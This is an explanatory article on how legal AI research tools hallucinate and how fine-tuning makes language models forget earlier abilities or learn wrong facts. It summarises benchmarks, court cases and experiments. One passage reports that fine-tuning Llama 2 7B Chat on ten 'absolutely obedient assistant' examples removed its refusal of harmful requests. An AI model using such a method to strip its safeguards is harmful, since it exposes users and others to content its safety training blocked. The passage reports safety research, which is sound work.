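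| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4 did without a search. But when the Westlaw and Practical Law tools gave a direct answer, it wasn't significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's. Ask Practical Law AI had a low overall hallucination rate mainly because it often failed to give a complete answer.

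The tools failed for different reasons. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations, and reasoning errors to 28%. For the Westlaw tool, the figures were 20% and 61%, so better search alone would have helped it less. Its answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, which gave it more chances to make a mistake. The tools did best on questions with false premises, which had often misled 2023 models when they answered without searching documents.

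### The vendors' objections

The first version of the study, published in May 2024, tested Ask Practical Law AI, which searches a collection of how-to guides and checklists, instead of Westlaw's main research tool. LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) reports that critics called this comparison unfair. Daniel Ho, one of the researchers, replied that Thomson Reuters had turned down three requests for access to the Westlaw tool. The company granted access after the study came out, and the Westlaw tool hallucinated about twice as often as the other two tools in the study.

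LexisNexis objected that Magesh and colleagues defined hallucination too broadly. It promised "hallucination-free linked legal citations", meaning that the links lead to real documents. They answer that a tool could meet this standard by linking every answer to *Brown v. Board of Education*. LexisNexis had also released a new version of its tool in late April 2024, too late for the test.

Mike Dahn, who heads Westlaw product management at Thomson Reuters, wrote that the company's tests showed about 90% accuracy on the questions customers ask. He suggested that the study found more errors because it included types of questions the tool rarely or never receives. The researchers reply that they never meant to estimate the everyday error rate. They chose hard questions because those are the ones lawyers most need to research, and only the vendors know what customers ask.

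A different mix of questions could explain part of the gap between 90% and 42%, but probably not all of it. Hallucination rates were also high on the general research questions, which resemble ordinary legal work. Dahn's post describes how lawyers graded the company's tests but doesn't include the questions or answers, so outsiders can't check the 90% figure.

### Newer tests of legal research

The 2024 results are a poor guide to today's products because vendors have since replaced both the tools and the models behind them. In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) tested newer Westlaw and LexisNexis features that survey the laws of all 50 states. They asked 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance and compared the answers with tables that US Department of Labor lawyers had compiled.

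Westlaw's tool was right 58% of the time and LexisNexis's 64%. About half of the Westlaw tool's "yes" answers were wrong. For example, it wrongly said that 20 states could recover overpaid food stamps from unemployment benefits, in some cases because it misread laws on child support. The LexisNexis tool made the opposite mistake, missing 71% of the provisions it should have found. It also changed 12 of 24 answers when the researchers asked about three states at a time instead of all 50.

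The Westlaw tool accepted only 300 characters per question, so the researchers had to leave out of its questions most of the background they gave the other tools. A lawyer using it would face the same limit.

STARA, a research tool that some of the same researchers had helped build, scored 83%. Before searching, it attaches the relevant definitions and cross-references to each provision. The researchers checked 181 apparent false positives, in which STARA had found a law missing from the official tables, and the law existed in 135 of them. Correcting the tables raised STARA's accuracy to 92%. The researchers didn't recheck all the commercial tools' answers, but on three sample questions only 5 of Westlaw's 47 apparent false positives were correct, so Westlaw's score would probably rise much less. STARA takes about 3.3 hours per question to survey 50 states one at a time, while the commercial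 vendors promise results in minutes.

The evaluation company Vals AI published more favourable results in October 2025. Its *VLAIR* put 200 American legal research questions to ChatGPT, three specialist tools and a group of lawyers. The four AI products scored within four points of one another, and LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that they beat the lawyers on accuracy. Alexi, one of the vendors, reports 80% accuracy for itself and 71% for the lawyers.

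These figures may overstate how well legal AI products perform as a group. According to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025), important vendors stayed out of the test, and at least one major vendor took part but kept its results private. The close scores suggest that a specialist legal tool doesn't always have a large advantage over a general chatbot.

### When one hallucination cancels all credit

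Much legal work starts with a client's own files. Harvey, a legal AI company, built its Legal Agent Benchmark around such files, which can include contracts, emails and firm templates. In one example, the model receives the contracts of a company for sale and must report which ones restrict a change of ownership. This tests the model's ability to find and use information in the files more than its ability to find the right precedent.

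Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*, the 120-task version, gives no credit for work that contains a material hallucination, meaning one that would mislead a reader on a substantive point. Three language models judge each piece of work against a list of criteria. A judge passes the work only if it meets every criterion, and the task's score is the share of judges that pass it.

These are some of the results as of late 2026, with each model at its highest effort setting:

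| Model | Score | Criteria met | Material hallucinations per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra for Law 6.2 (OpenAI) | 20.8% | 94.4% | 0.03 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 15.0% | 93.8% | 0.06 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (Meta) | 8.9% | 96.0% | 1.68 |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 8.6% | 90.6% | 0.03 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 7.2% | 91.0% | 0.75 |

Hallucinations explain little of the OpenAI models' low scores. Astra for Law averages 0.03 hallucinations per task, so at most about 3% of its tasks can contain one. Most of its lost credit comes from the rule that the work must meet every criterion. For example, if a task had 25 criteria and a model had an independent 94.4% chance of meeting each one, it would meet all of them only 24% of the time.

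The hallucination rule matters much more for Muse Spark 1.3. It meets a larger share of the criteria than any other model in the table, but it averages more than one material hallucination per task. GPT-6 Astra omits more but rarely invents anything, and it gets almost the same score. A supervising lawyer can often spot an omission with a checklist, but has to go back to the documents to find an invented contract term. The judges are language models, so they may miss some hallucinations.

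### A brief with real cases and false quotations

In *United States v. Farris* (2026), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, examined briefs drafted with CoCounsel, Westlaw's AI platform. The lawyer, Steven Howe, was challenging a client's sentence. A staff member had uploaded documents from the trial court to CoCounsel, which produced a first draft. Howe worked on the main brief for six hours but didn't properly check its citations. The judges became suspicious partly because the file was named "CoCounsel Skill Results".

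The three citations they questioned were to real authorities, but the quotations attributed to them were invented. The brief also claimed that the court had reversed a sentence increase in *United States v. Washington*, when the court had upheld it. It also misrepresented *United States v. Anthony*. The court removed Howe from the case and denied him payment for the appeal.

*Farris* shows that a product from a major legal publisher can attach false quotations to real cases. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites the case as an example of hallucination by retrieval tools, but the judges didn't establish whether CoCounsel had searched Westlaw's case law for the draft or worked only from the uploaded documents, so the case isn't clear evidence of a retrieval failure.

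### What citation checkers can establish

An automatic citation checker could have flagged the three quotations. Such programs find each citation in a draft, look up the source, compare the names and numbers, and search the source's text for the quoted words. Newer ones use a language model to check whether the source supports the claim.

In the test by Liu and colleagues, which consisted mostly of excerpts from briefs with planted errors, GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors when it could search and 58.2% when it couldn't. But only 40.8% of the passages it flagged contained a planted error. Claude Code, an Anthropic agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, found 62.8% of the errors, and 76.1% of its flags were right. At these rates, in a draft with ten errors, GPT-5 would find about eight and raise 12 false alarms, while Claude Code would find about six and raise two.

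A careful brief contains a smaller share of errors than the test did, so a larger share of the flags would be false alarms. Long briefs are also harder to check. GPT-5 ran out of its 30 permitted steps on 29.5% of the test items, although the excerpts had a median of two citations and the longest brief the researchers collected had more than 1,000 citations. Still, the agents found more than ten citation errors that lawyers had made in the original briefs, which all predated ChatGPT.

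Gaps in access to court decisions also limit these programs. GPT-5 wrongly flagged 25% of the correct citations that were missing from the free database CourtListener. The problem is smaller in Canada, where the free database CanLII covers all the courts and is generally complete for decisions after 2001, so a failed search there is much stronger evidence that a recent case doesn't exist.

Finding a case name in a database doesn't prove that the case is real. When the judge in *Mata v. Avianca* attached the invented *Varghese* opinion to his ruling, Westlaw and Lexis loaded its full text, with links from its citations. They removed the text within days and now put warnings on decisions that discuss invented authorities. A search for an invented case's name can still lead to one of those decisions.

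Deciding whether a source supports a claim takes legal judgement. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a dissent, an agency's web page and a controlling statute can't support the same kinds of claim, even if all three are real and quoted correctly. Checking whether a case is still good law doesn't settle the question either. In one example from Magesh and colleagues, Lexis+ AI answered a question about abortion law by citing *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, a real case that no court had overturned and that LexisNexis's own citation service marked with a positive symbol. But the answer came from a passage describing *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022.

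## How fine-tuning overwrites earlier abilities

Fine-tuning can damage older abilities in the same way that one training step on a favourable review worsened the prediction for a negative one. The damage is easy to calculate in a model with only two weights. The model takes two input numbers, multiplies each by its corresponding weight, and adds the results. With weights (1, 0), it answers 1 for the input (1, 0), which is the old ability the developer wants to keep.

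The developer now trains the model to answer 0 for a new input, (0.8, 0.6). Its current answer is 0.8, so the error is 0.8. A gradient step changes each weight in proportion to the error and to the input number that the weight multiplies. With a step size of 1, the new weights are

(1, 0) − 0.8 × (0.8, 0.6) = (0.36, −0.48)

The model's output for the new input is now 0.36 × 0.8 − 0.48 × 0.6 = 0, as intended, but its output for the old input has fallen from 1 to 0.36. Many small steps would lead to the same weights, since each would move them in the same direction.

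The old answer fell by 0.64, which is the error on the new example (0.8) times the overlap between the two inputs (also 0.8). The overlap is found by multiplying the matching numbers in the two inputs and adding the results, 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6. An input at right angles to the old one, such as (0, 1), has zero overlap with it. Training the model to answer 1 for that input changes the weights from (1, 0) to (1, 1) but leaves the old answer at 1.

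The weights (1, −1.33) give the right answer for both inputs, so the model had enough capacity to retain the first answer while learning the second. Training on both examples together would find those weights, but training stops at the nearest weights that fit the new example when it is the only one used.

In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) derive the same product for a simplified network that stores facts. When the network trains on new facts, the hidden state for an old fact moves by overlap times error, averaged over the new facts.

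### From small networks to language models

Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described the problem in 1989, calling it "catastrophic interference" in networks that learn one set of material after another. Robert French reviewed the research in 1999 under the name "catastrophic forgetting". In 2023 Yun Luo and colleagues published one of the first studies of it in large language models.

Fine-tuning can make a language model lose much of what it learned in pretraining, though rarely all of it. In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), supervised fine-tuning lowered scores for general abilities by an average of 33.2 percentage points. In one case, it raised a model's accuracy in mathematics from 40.6% to 65.0%, but the model stopped following instructions about the format of its answers.

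Fine-tuning also damages some abilities more than others. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama 3 8B on LIMO, a small set of worked mathematics problems, lowered its performance by 12% on engineering questions, 3.7% on law and 0.1% on business. An accounting firm that tested such a model only on business questions would find almost no decline.

### SFT and reinforcement learning at equal skill

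The training method makes a large difference to how much a model forgets. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) fine-tuned the small open model Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use. They also taught a robot-control model to pick up a can.

For the SFT data, DeepSeek R1 wrote up to 16 solutions to each mathematics problem, and the researchers kept one that reached the right answer. GPT-4o did the same for chemistry. The RL reward depended only on whether the model's answer was right. The researchers then tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks covering common sense, general knowledge, common misconceptions, instruction following and programming. They tested the robot model on opening and closing drawers.

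A model that learns little of the new task will usually forget little too, so a fair comparison requires models that perform equally well on the new task. The researchers trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved between learning and forgetting. As accuracy on the new task rose, scores on the old benchmarks stayed almost level with RL but fell with SFT. The difference was largest in mathematics, where even small gains from SFT came with large losses on the old benchmarks.

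Larger models were no less prone to forgetting. The researchers repeated the SFT experiment on chemistry with Qwen models of 3, 7 and 14 billion weights. The larger ones started with higher scores, but none of the three reached high accuracy in chemistry without losing a substantial part of its earlier abilities.

### Predicting forgetting from KL divergence

Shenfeld and colleagues then looked for a measure that predicts forgetting under either method. The best predictor was KL(old‖new), calculated on questions from the new task. A developer can measure it during training without testing any of the old abilities, which are too numerous to test in full.

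Language models are expensive to train hundreds of times, so the researchers developed the idea on a tiny network. They first trained it on images of handwritten digits and of clothing, then fine-tuned it only to tell even digits from odd ones. Any even digit counted as a correct answer for an image of an even digit, so there were many ways to be right. Forgetting was the drop in accuracy on clothing. With about 500 runs for each training method, they compared possible predictors by R², the share of the variation in forgetting that a fitted curve accounts for:

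| Measure of how far the network moved | R² |
|---|---|
| KL(old‖new) | 0.96 |
| KL(new‖old) | 0.93 |
| Change in the network's internal activity | 0.52–0.55 |
| Change in the weights | 0.34–0.58 |

The results for SFT and RL fell on the same curve. The fit was weaker in the language models (R² of 0.71), which the researchers attribute to noise in their estimates of KL divergence and accuracy.

If KL divergence determines forgetting, SFT should cause little forgetting when its example answers require only a small change in the network's predictions. The researchers tested this on the digit task by calculating "oracle" labels, the fully correct labels closest to the network's existing predictions. SFT on these labels caused less forgetting than RL, and SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained network did about as well as RL. Forgetting in the digit task therefore depended on which answers the network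 learned to give, and SFT could teach answers that caused little forgetting.

Other experiments fit this explanation. In *GFT* (2026), SFT moved a small mathematics model furthest from its starting point and caused the largest losses, while RL kept it close. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), SFT on answers written by Qwen3-32B made a smaller Qwen model forget much less than a Gemma model, whose own answers were less like Qwen3-32B's. The smaller Qwen model even beat the RL-trained models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions outside its training.

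### Why learning from its own answers changes a model less

Suppose a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time, in three different wordings. Wording A makes up 30% of all its answers, B 9% and C 1%. The other 60% of its answers are wrong.

In a simple form of RL, the model generates answers, a program discards the wrong ones, and training makes the rest more likely. Wording A appears most often among the correct answers, so it gets the most reinforcement. If training keeps the three wordings in their original proportions, the model ends up using A 75% of the time, B 22.5% and C 2.5%. KL(new‖old) is then log₂(1 ÷ 0.4), or 1.3 bits.

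If the SFT examples all use wording C instead, the model learns to use C every time, and KL(new‖old) is log₂(1 ÷ 0.01), or 6.6 bits. Both models now answer correctly every time, but the second has moved much further from the original model, which used wording C only 1% of the time.

Shenfeld and colleagues prove that removing a model's wrong answers and keeping the relative probabilities of its right ones gives the smallest KL(new‖old) of any model that is always right. They also prove that RL with a right-or-wrong reward leads to the always-right model closest to the old one, under conditions that real neural networks don't generally meet. These proofs support their rule for predicting forgetting only indirectly, because the proofs concern KL(new‖old) and the rule uses KL(old‖new).

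*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a model made of two parts, one for old behaviour and one for new. If the SFT data contains only new behaviour, the best fit gives the old part a weight of zero, even though that part was already correct. RL barely disturbs the old part. But in this theory RL's target includes the old behaviour, so the comparison favours RL from the start. The theory can't explain the results of Shenfeld and colleagues, who used no such target and no penalty for drifting from the original model.

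### Own answers or wrong answers?

Unlike SFT, RL can make wrong answers less likely as well as reinforce right ones, which could also explain its advantage. According to Shenfeld and colleagues, the original version of *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training* (Lai, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gave this explanation.

To separate the two explanations, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four training methods on the chemistry questions. Two methods trained the model on its own answers, and two used answers from other models. In each pair, only one method learned from wrong answers as well as right ones. In the first pair, this was GRPO. Both methods that used the model's own answers caused little forgetting, and the other two caused much more. Learning from wrong answers made little difference.

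Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, came to the same conclusion with Llama and Qwen models. They compared SFT and GRPO with REINFORCE, an older and simpler form of RL that doesn't score each answer against the others in its group. The results for Llama 3.1 8B, in percentage points, were:

| New task | SFT: new task / other tasks | REINFORCE: new task / other tasks | GRPO: new task / other tasks |
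|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | +25.2 / −27.8 | +17.8 / −7.7 | +18.4 / −3.4 |
| General knowledge | +11.1 / −38.5 | +8.6 / +0.1 | +14.6 / +0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | +25.5 / −36.4 | +7.5 / +0.8 | +60.4 / +0.5 |

The model learned less with REINFORCE than with GRPO, but both methods damaged its earlier abilities far less than SFT did. Removing GRPO's penalty for drifting from the original model made little difference in most cases.

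To limit forgetting, the training answers have to come from the model as it is now. When Chen and colleagues collected correct answers from the starting model and used them for SFT, the model still forgot a lot. When they collected fresh answers before each pass through the training questions, it forgot little or nothing. This is a problem for the simplest version of the KL explanation, because correct answers from the starting model are the closest possible target to that model. Repeated training on a fixed set of them may push the model well beyond that target.

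In the current version of their study, from June 2026, Lai and colleagues give a different reason for RL's advantage. GRPO changes nothing when all the answers to a question earn the same reward, whereas SFT pushes the model towards the example answer every time, even when the question is far too hard for it. This fits with the importance of the model's own answers, since a model can't be rewarded for an answer it never produces.

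Lai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images and text, on seven tasks in turn. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) cut its score on MMMU, a test of college-level questions with images, from 52.1% to 40.1%, while GRPO, a reinforcement learning (RL) method, raised it to 54.2%. However, the two models hadn't learned the new tasks equally well. On questions about medical pathology images, one of the seven, the SFT model scored 62.2% and the GRPO model only 41.3%. RL also doesn't always protect earlier abilities, since another RL method, ReMax, lowered the score on a general knowledge test by 12.1 points.

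In simulations, Chen and colleagues also found limits to RL's advantage. RL also caused forgetting when the new behaviour was very different from anything the model already did. When they represented the model as a single bell curve, RL caused slightly more forgetting than SFT. RL did better only when the model had separate parts for old and new behaviour, which they argue is closer to a real language model.

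### Is KL divergence enough?

Chen and colleagues also checked how well KL(old‖new) predicted forgetting in their own experiments. Across two small models, three training methods and three tasks, the correlation was only 0.52. A small Qwen model lost 14.0 points on other tasks after SFT on its own answers to knowledge questions, with a KL divergence of 3.0. It lost only 6.2 points after SFT on another model's answers to instruction-following prompts, even though the divergence was 47.8.

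Some of this mismatch may come from combining different tasks, because KL divergence is summed over an answer's tokens and so tends to be larger for longer answers. But the mismatch sometimes appeared within a single task too. On knowledge questions, SFT on another model's answers moved a small Llama model further from its starting point than SFT on its own answers, yet caused less forgetting.

In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct after training it on science questions with either reinforcement learning (RL) or supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They identified the attention heads, small units of the attention mechanism, that the model relied on to answer chemistry questions. The original model used 297 of them. The RL model still used about 68% of these, compared with 52% for the SFT model. The RL model also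 kept more of its earlier abilities, even though its KL divergence from the original was larger.

That result contradicts the idea that a smaller KL divergence always means less forgetting, but it isn't a direct test of the rule Shenfeld and colleagues proposed. Rojas Nunez and colleagues measured KL divergence on the old tasks instead of the new one. They also started RL from the SFT model, so they tested the effect of adding RL after SFT. Because they found the attention heads using chemistry questions, the overlap doesn't show whether the parts of the network that support other abilities survived.

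KL divergence is therefore a useful warning sign for a developer, particularly when comparing versions of a model trained on the same task, but it can't replace testing the abilities the developer wants to keep. Shenfeld and colleagues say they don't know why a larger change on the new task disrupts older abilities, or whether the rule holds for the largest models.

### Does a smaller step size prevent the damage?

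Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities*, argue that much of the damage blamed on SFT comes from too high a learning rate, the setting that controls how much each training step changes the model. They fine-tuned three small models on medical calculations based on patient notes, then tested them on instruction following, school mathematics and programming.

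With a learning rate of 5 millionths, the models averaged 56% on the medical task and 38% on the general tests. With a rate of 1 millionth, they averaged 53% and 69%. The models trained at the lower rate scored about 2 points lower on the medical task but 31 points higher on the general tests.

In the two-weight model, the step size made no difference to the final result. In a large network it can, because a gradient is accurate only close to the current weights, so one large step can have side effects that several small ones avoid. Lin and colleagues derive an upper limit on the damage for a given improvement on the new task:

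damage ≤ k₁ · improvement + k₂ · improvement² · step size

Here k₁ and k₂ depend on the model and the data. Smaller steps shrink only the second term, so some damage may remain under the theory, as it did in some of the experiments.

The limit also depends on tokens that the model considers very unlikely, which produce large updates. Examples with written-out reasoning usually contain more of these tokens than examples with only a final answer. This may explain why larger steps did less harm when Lin and colleagues trained a model to give only the category of a shopping result. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) gives a related limit for a single step. This limit is proportional to the learning rate times the square root of the loss, so it halves if the loss falls from 4 to 1 at the same learning rate. The risk is therefore usually greatest at the start,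 when the model's predictions for the new examples are worst.

The studies that compared SFT with RL used very different learning rates, shown here in millionths:

| Study | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | 1 and 5 | not tested |
| Chen and colleagues, larger models | 5 | 5 |
| Chen and colleagues, smaller models | 100 | 100 |
| Lai and colleagues | 10 | 1 |
| Shenfeld and colleagues, language models | 10–90 | 10–50 |

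Lai and colleagues used a learning rate ten times as high for SFT as for RL, which could account for part of the gap they found. Shenfeld and colleagues tried similar ranges for both methods, so learning rates are a less likely explanation for their results. But their lowest rate for SFT was ten times the one that worked well for Lin and colleagues. Neither Lai's study nor Shenfeld's shows whether SFT with a very low learning rate could preserve earlier abilities as well as RL does when both learn the new task equally well.

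A low learning rate may also fail to teach the new task. When Chen and colleagues cut the learning rate for supervised fine-tuning (SFT) from 0.0001 to 0.00001, the models forgot less but never became as good at the new task, even with five times as many passes through the data. A developer therefore has to find a suitable rate for each task by testing both the new skill and the old ones.

### Lost or only hidden?

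After fine-tuning, a model can fail to retrieve facts that are still in its weights. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, call this spurious forgetting.

Researchers tested for forgetting with invented people, so that they knew exactly what the model had learned. They pretrained a model on the birthdays, universities, employers and other details of 100,000 people, then taught it to answer questions about them. Next, they trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 training steps, its accuracy on questions about the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

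To find out whether the facts were still there, the researchers took copies of the model from different points in training. They briefly retrained each copy on half of the original questions and tested it on the other half. The retraining could restore the model's ability to answer such questions, but it didn't include the answers to the test. The copy taken after the first 150 steps of training on the new people scored nearly 100%, and the copy from the end of that training scored 96%. If the model had lost the facts, the scores would have been close to zero.

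The same thing can happen to a model's safety training. Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on ten examples that gave it the identity of an absolutely obedient assistant. The share of harmful requests it resisted fell from 100% to zero. Training it on ten example refusals brought that share back to about 99%, which suggests that the original safety training had mostly survived.

Palit and colleagues found that hidden facts can sometimes return without retraining on old material. They trained a small model on two groups of invented people, drawing each group's hometowns and other details from a separate list of possible answers. They then fine-tuned it on new people whose details came from the second list. Recall of the first group's details collapsed, partly recovered as the model learned the new facts, and then slowly declined.

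The overlap calculation explains the collapse. Questions about hometowns have similar wording, so the hidden states for people in the first and second groups overlap. The model quickly learns that the new answers come from the second list, and this moves the hidden states for everyone in the same direction. It then gives answers from the second list for the first group too. Once the model has learned the individual new facts, this shared movement interferes with correct answers, and further training partly reverses it. The slow decline comes from smaller changes that affect each old fact differently. Subtracting the shared part of the change from the model's outputs removed the collapse and left only the slow decline.

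OLMo 2 1B, a model pretrained on real text, showed a similar pattern. Its recall of old facts fell and then recovered when it was fine-tuned on invented people, but never recovered when it was fine-tuned on real products and their manufacturers. A product's type helps predict its manufacturer, so the shared movement stayed useful and training did not reverse it. Even then, most of the old facts were still in the weights. Removing the single strongest direction of change from each set of weights brought those facts back, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect.

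Larger learning rates deepened the temporary collapse in the small model. Some of the damage that Lin and colleagues measured at higher rates may therefore also have come from knowledge being hidden rather than permanently lost, but their benchmark scores can't distinguish the two.

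## How teaching a model new facts makes it wrong about old ones

A model that has lost a fact usually gives a different answer with the same confidence, so the user sees a hallucination. Developers can cause such errors just by including facts that are new to the model in its fine-tuning examples.

### Sorting facts by what the model knows

An early controlled test came from Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They used PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, and questions built from Wikidata, a public database of facts. To find out what the model knew, they put each question to it in ten different prompts. For each prompt they collected its most likely answer and 16 answers chosen partly at random. They then sorted the questions into four groups:

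| Group | How the model answered | Example | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Most likely answer right in every prompt | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) | 24% |
| Maybe known | Most likely answer right in some prompts | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) | 23% |
| Weakly known | Only some of the random answers right | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) | 17% |
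| Unknown | Never right | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) | 36% |

The researchers fine-tuned copies of the model on sets of equal size that contained different shares of unknown facts. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. At the best stopping point, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, it had learned few of them, and they had done almost no harm. After 50 passes it had learned them all, and its accuracy on other questions had dropped. A simple formula accounts for 86% of the variation in accuracy:

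accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known facts learned ÷ all examples) − 8.3 × (unknown facts learned ÷ all examples)

If half the examples are unknown facts, learning all of them should lower accuracy by 8.3 × 0.5, or about 4.2 points. Measured accuracy fell by the same amount, from 43.0% at the best stopping point to 38.8% after 50 passes.

These averages include many questions the model could never answer. The damage to facts it knew well could be far larger. When the training set consisted only of unknown facts, accuracy on highly known facts fell from 95.6% at the best stopping point to 55.8% after 50 passes.

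Accuracy also fell on seven kinds of question absent from the training set, by roughly a third as much. Learning where unfamiliar places are could make the model wrong about who founded a company. Gekhman and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had learned to give answers that weren't based on what it knew.

They also tried replacing the answers to the unknown examples with "I don't know". Accuracy on the questions the model chose to answer then stayed at 61.8%, however long the training lasted. At the best stopping point, it answered 58.7% of the questions, so it got about 36% of all questions right and 22% wrong, while a model trained to answer everything got 43% right and 57% wrong.

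### A drop of 15 points

Kaplan and colleagues repeated the experiment with a test set of only facts the model knew well. They used two sizes of Qwen 2.5, with 1.5 and 7 billion weights, and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. Each model trained on 8,000 highly known and 8,000 unknown facts of four kinds, such as which country a place is in and what language a work is in. They kept a further set of highly known facts out of training.

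In the smallest model, accuracy on these held-out facts reached 93% within the first two passes, while the model was learning the question format. It then fell to 78% as the model learned the new facts, and levelled off once it had learned nearly all of them. When the researchers left the new facts out of the fine-tuning, accuracy stayed near 96%, so the new facts had caused the drop. The two larger models ended at 85–86% with the new facts and 95–97% without them.

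Accuracy fell more on less firmly known facts. On "maybe known" facts, it fell from about 64% to 43% in the smallest model and by 18–19 points in the larger ones. Leaving out new facts didn't prevent every loss in accuracy. In the smallest model, training only on highly known facts cut accuracy on weakly known facts from about 16% to 4–5%, while training that included the unknown facts left it at about 14%.

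### Habit, capacity or interference?

Kaplan and colleagues compared three explanations for the drop:

- **A habit of answering.** Every training example contains an answer, so the model learns to produce one whether or not it knows the fact. The harm should then be similar for any unknown facts.
- **Limited capacity.** New facts take up space and push out old ones. The harm should then grow with the number of new facts, whatever they are about.
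- **Interference.** New facts disturb old facts about similar subjects. The harm should then depend on how closely the new subjects resemble the old ones.

To test them, the researchers invented places and assigned each to a real country. Some names combined parts of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others were random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The question was always which country a place was in. The number of new facts ranged from 1,000 to a million.

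The model learned all the new facts in every case. Its accuracy on real places fell by 39 points when the new facts used a million place-like names, but by only 0 to 4 points when they used random identifiers, however many there were. The drops were similar when the countries were replaced with invented names or random labels, at 38–41 points for place-like names and about 4 for random identifiers.

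The researchers then made the place-like names gradually less so, by replacing one or two of their tokens with tokens from random identifiers. Before any fine-tuning, they measured how similar the model's hidden states for these names were to its hidden states for real cities. On this scale, 1 means that two hidden states point in the same direction and 0 means that they are at right angles. They taught the model 10,000 facts of each type:

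| Type of name | Similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost on real places |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| One token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Place-like name | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

These results are strong evidence against limited capacity as the cause of the forgetting, because a random identifier should take at least as much memory as a place-like name. A rough calculation supports this. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) estimates that a model can store 2 bits of knowledge per weight, or about 3 billion bits for the smallest Qwen model. Even at 100 bits per fact, a million new facts would need only about 3% of that, although pretraining may already have filled much of the space.

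The evidence against a habit of answering as a cause is weaker. A question about "Loc_fcfb46ee" looks nothing like an ordinary question, so the model could learn to guess about strange identifiers without guessing more about cities. The partly altered names have the same problem, since each replaced token makes them look stranger. Interference between places also doesn't readily explain why the earlier study found harm to questions about founders. Interference is the best-supported explanation for the large losses among similar subjects, but a habit of answering may add to them.

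Changes inside the network also suggest interference. In every condition, the hidden states for held-out places shifted by about 5% as the model learned the question format. The shift stayed at that level with random identifiers but grew to about 11% with place-like names.

### Why Milan drifts towards Greece

Kaplan and colleagues explain the effect of similarity by treating the model's store of facts as an associative memory, an idea they take from *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (2024). Each subject has a list of numbers called a key, and each possible answer has its own list. A single table of weights links subjects to answers. When a user asks which country Milan is in, the model uses the table to turn Milan's key into a score for every country, then answers with the country that scores highest.

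Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece changes this shared table, and so it also changes the scores for Milan. For any answer, such as Greece, the change in Milan's score is

step size × answer term × overlap between the keys of Bergadena and Milan

The answer term is the same for every old subject. It measures how far the training step pushes the model towards that answer, given what the model already predicted for Bergadena. The overlap then determines how much of that push also applies to Milan, as in the two-weight model of fine-tuning.

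Suppose Italy scores 2 points higher than Greece for Milan, and each training step on Bergadena raises Greece's score relative to Italy's by 0.01 for Bergadena. If the keys for Milan and Bergadena overlap by 0.7, each step also narrows the gap for Milan by 0.007. After 286 steps, the model would place Milan in Greece. With an overlap of 0.1, that would take 2,000 steps.

In the experiment, the new places were spread over many countries, so the pushes partly cancelled out. The researchers derive an upper bound on the typical size of the remaining disturbance. The bound is proportional to the step size and to the square root of S, the sum of the squared overlaps between the old subject and all the new ones. The model forgets the old fact when the disturbance exceeds the right answer's lead over the next most likely answer. Facts with a small lead should therefore be forgotten first, which fits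 the finding that the model forgot "maybe known" facts more often.

The theory ranks the four types of name correctly, but it doesn't fully fit the measured similarities. With an average similarity of 0.45, a million random identifiers give an S of at least 1,000,000 × 0.45², or about 200,000. For 10,000 place-like names, S can't exceed 10,000, because no similarity is above 1. The identifiers should therefore have done more harm, but they caused a drop of about 4 points, compared with 10.3 for the names. One possible reason is that part of the measured similarity is common to all names and doesn't affect which country the model picks. Kaplan and colleagues say that the theory predicts only the order of the results.

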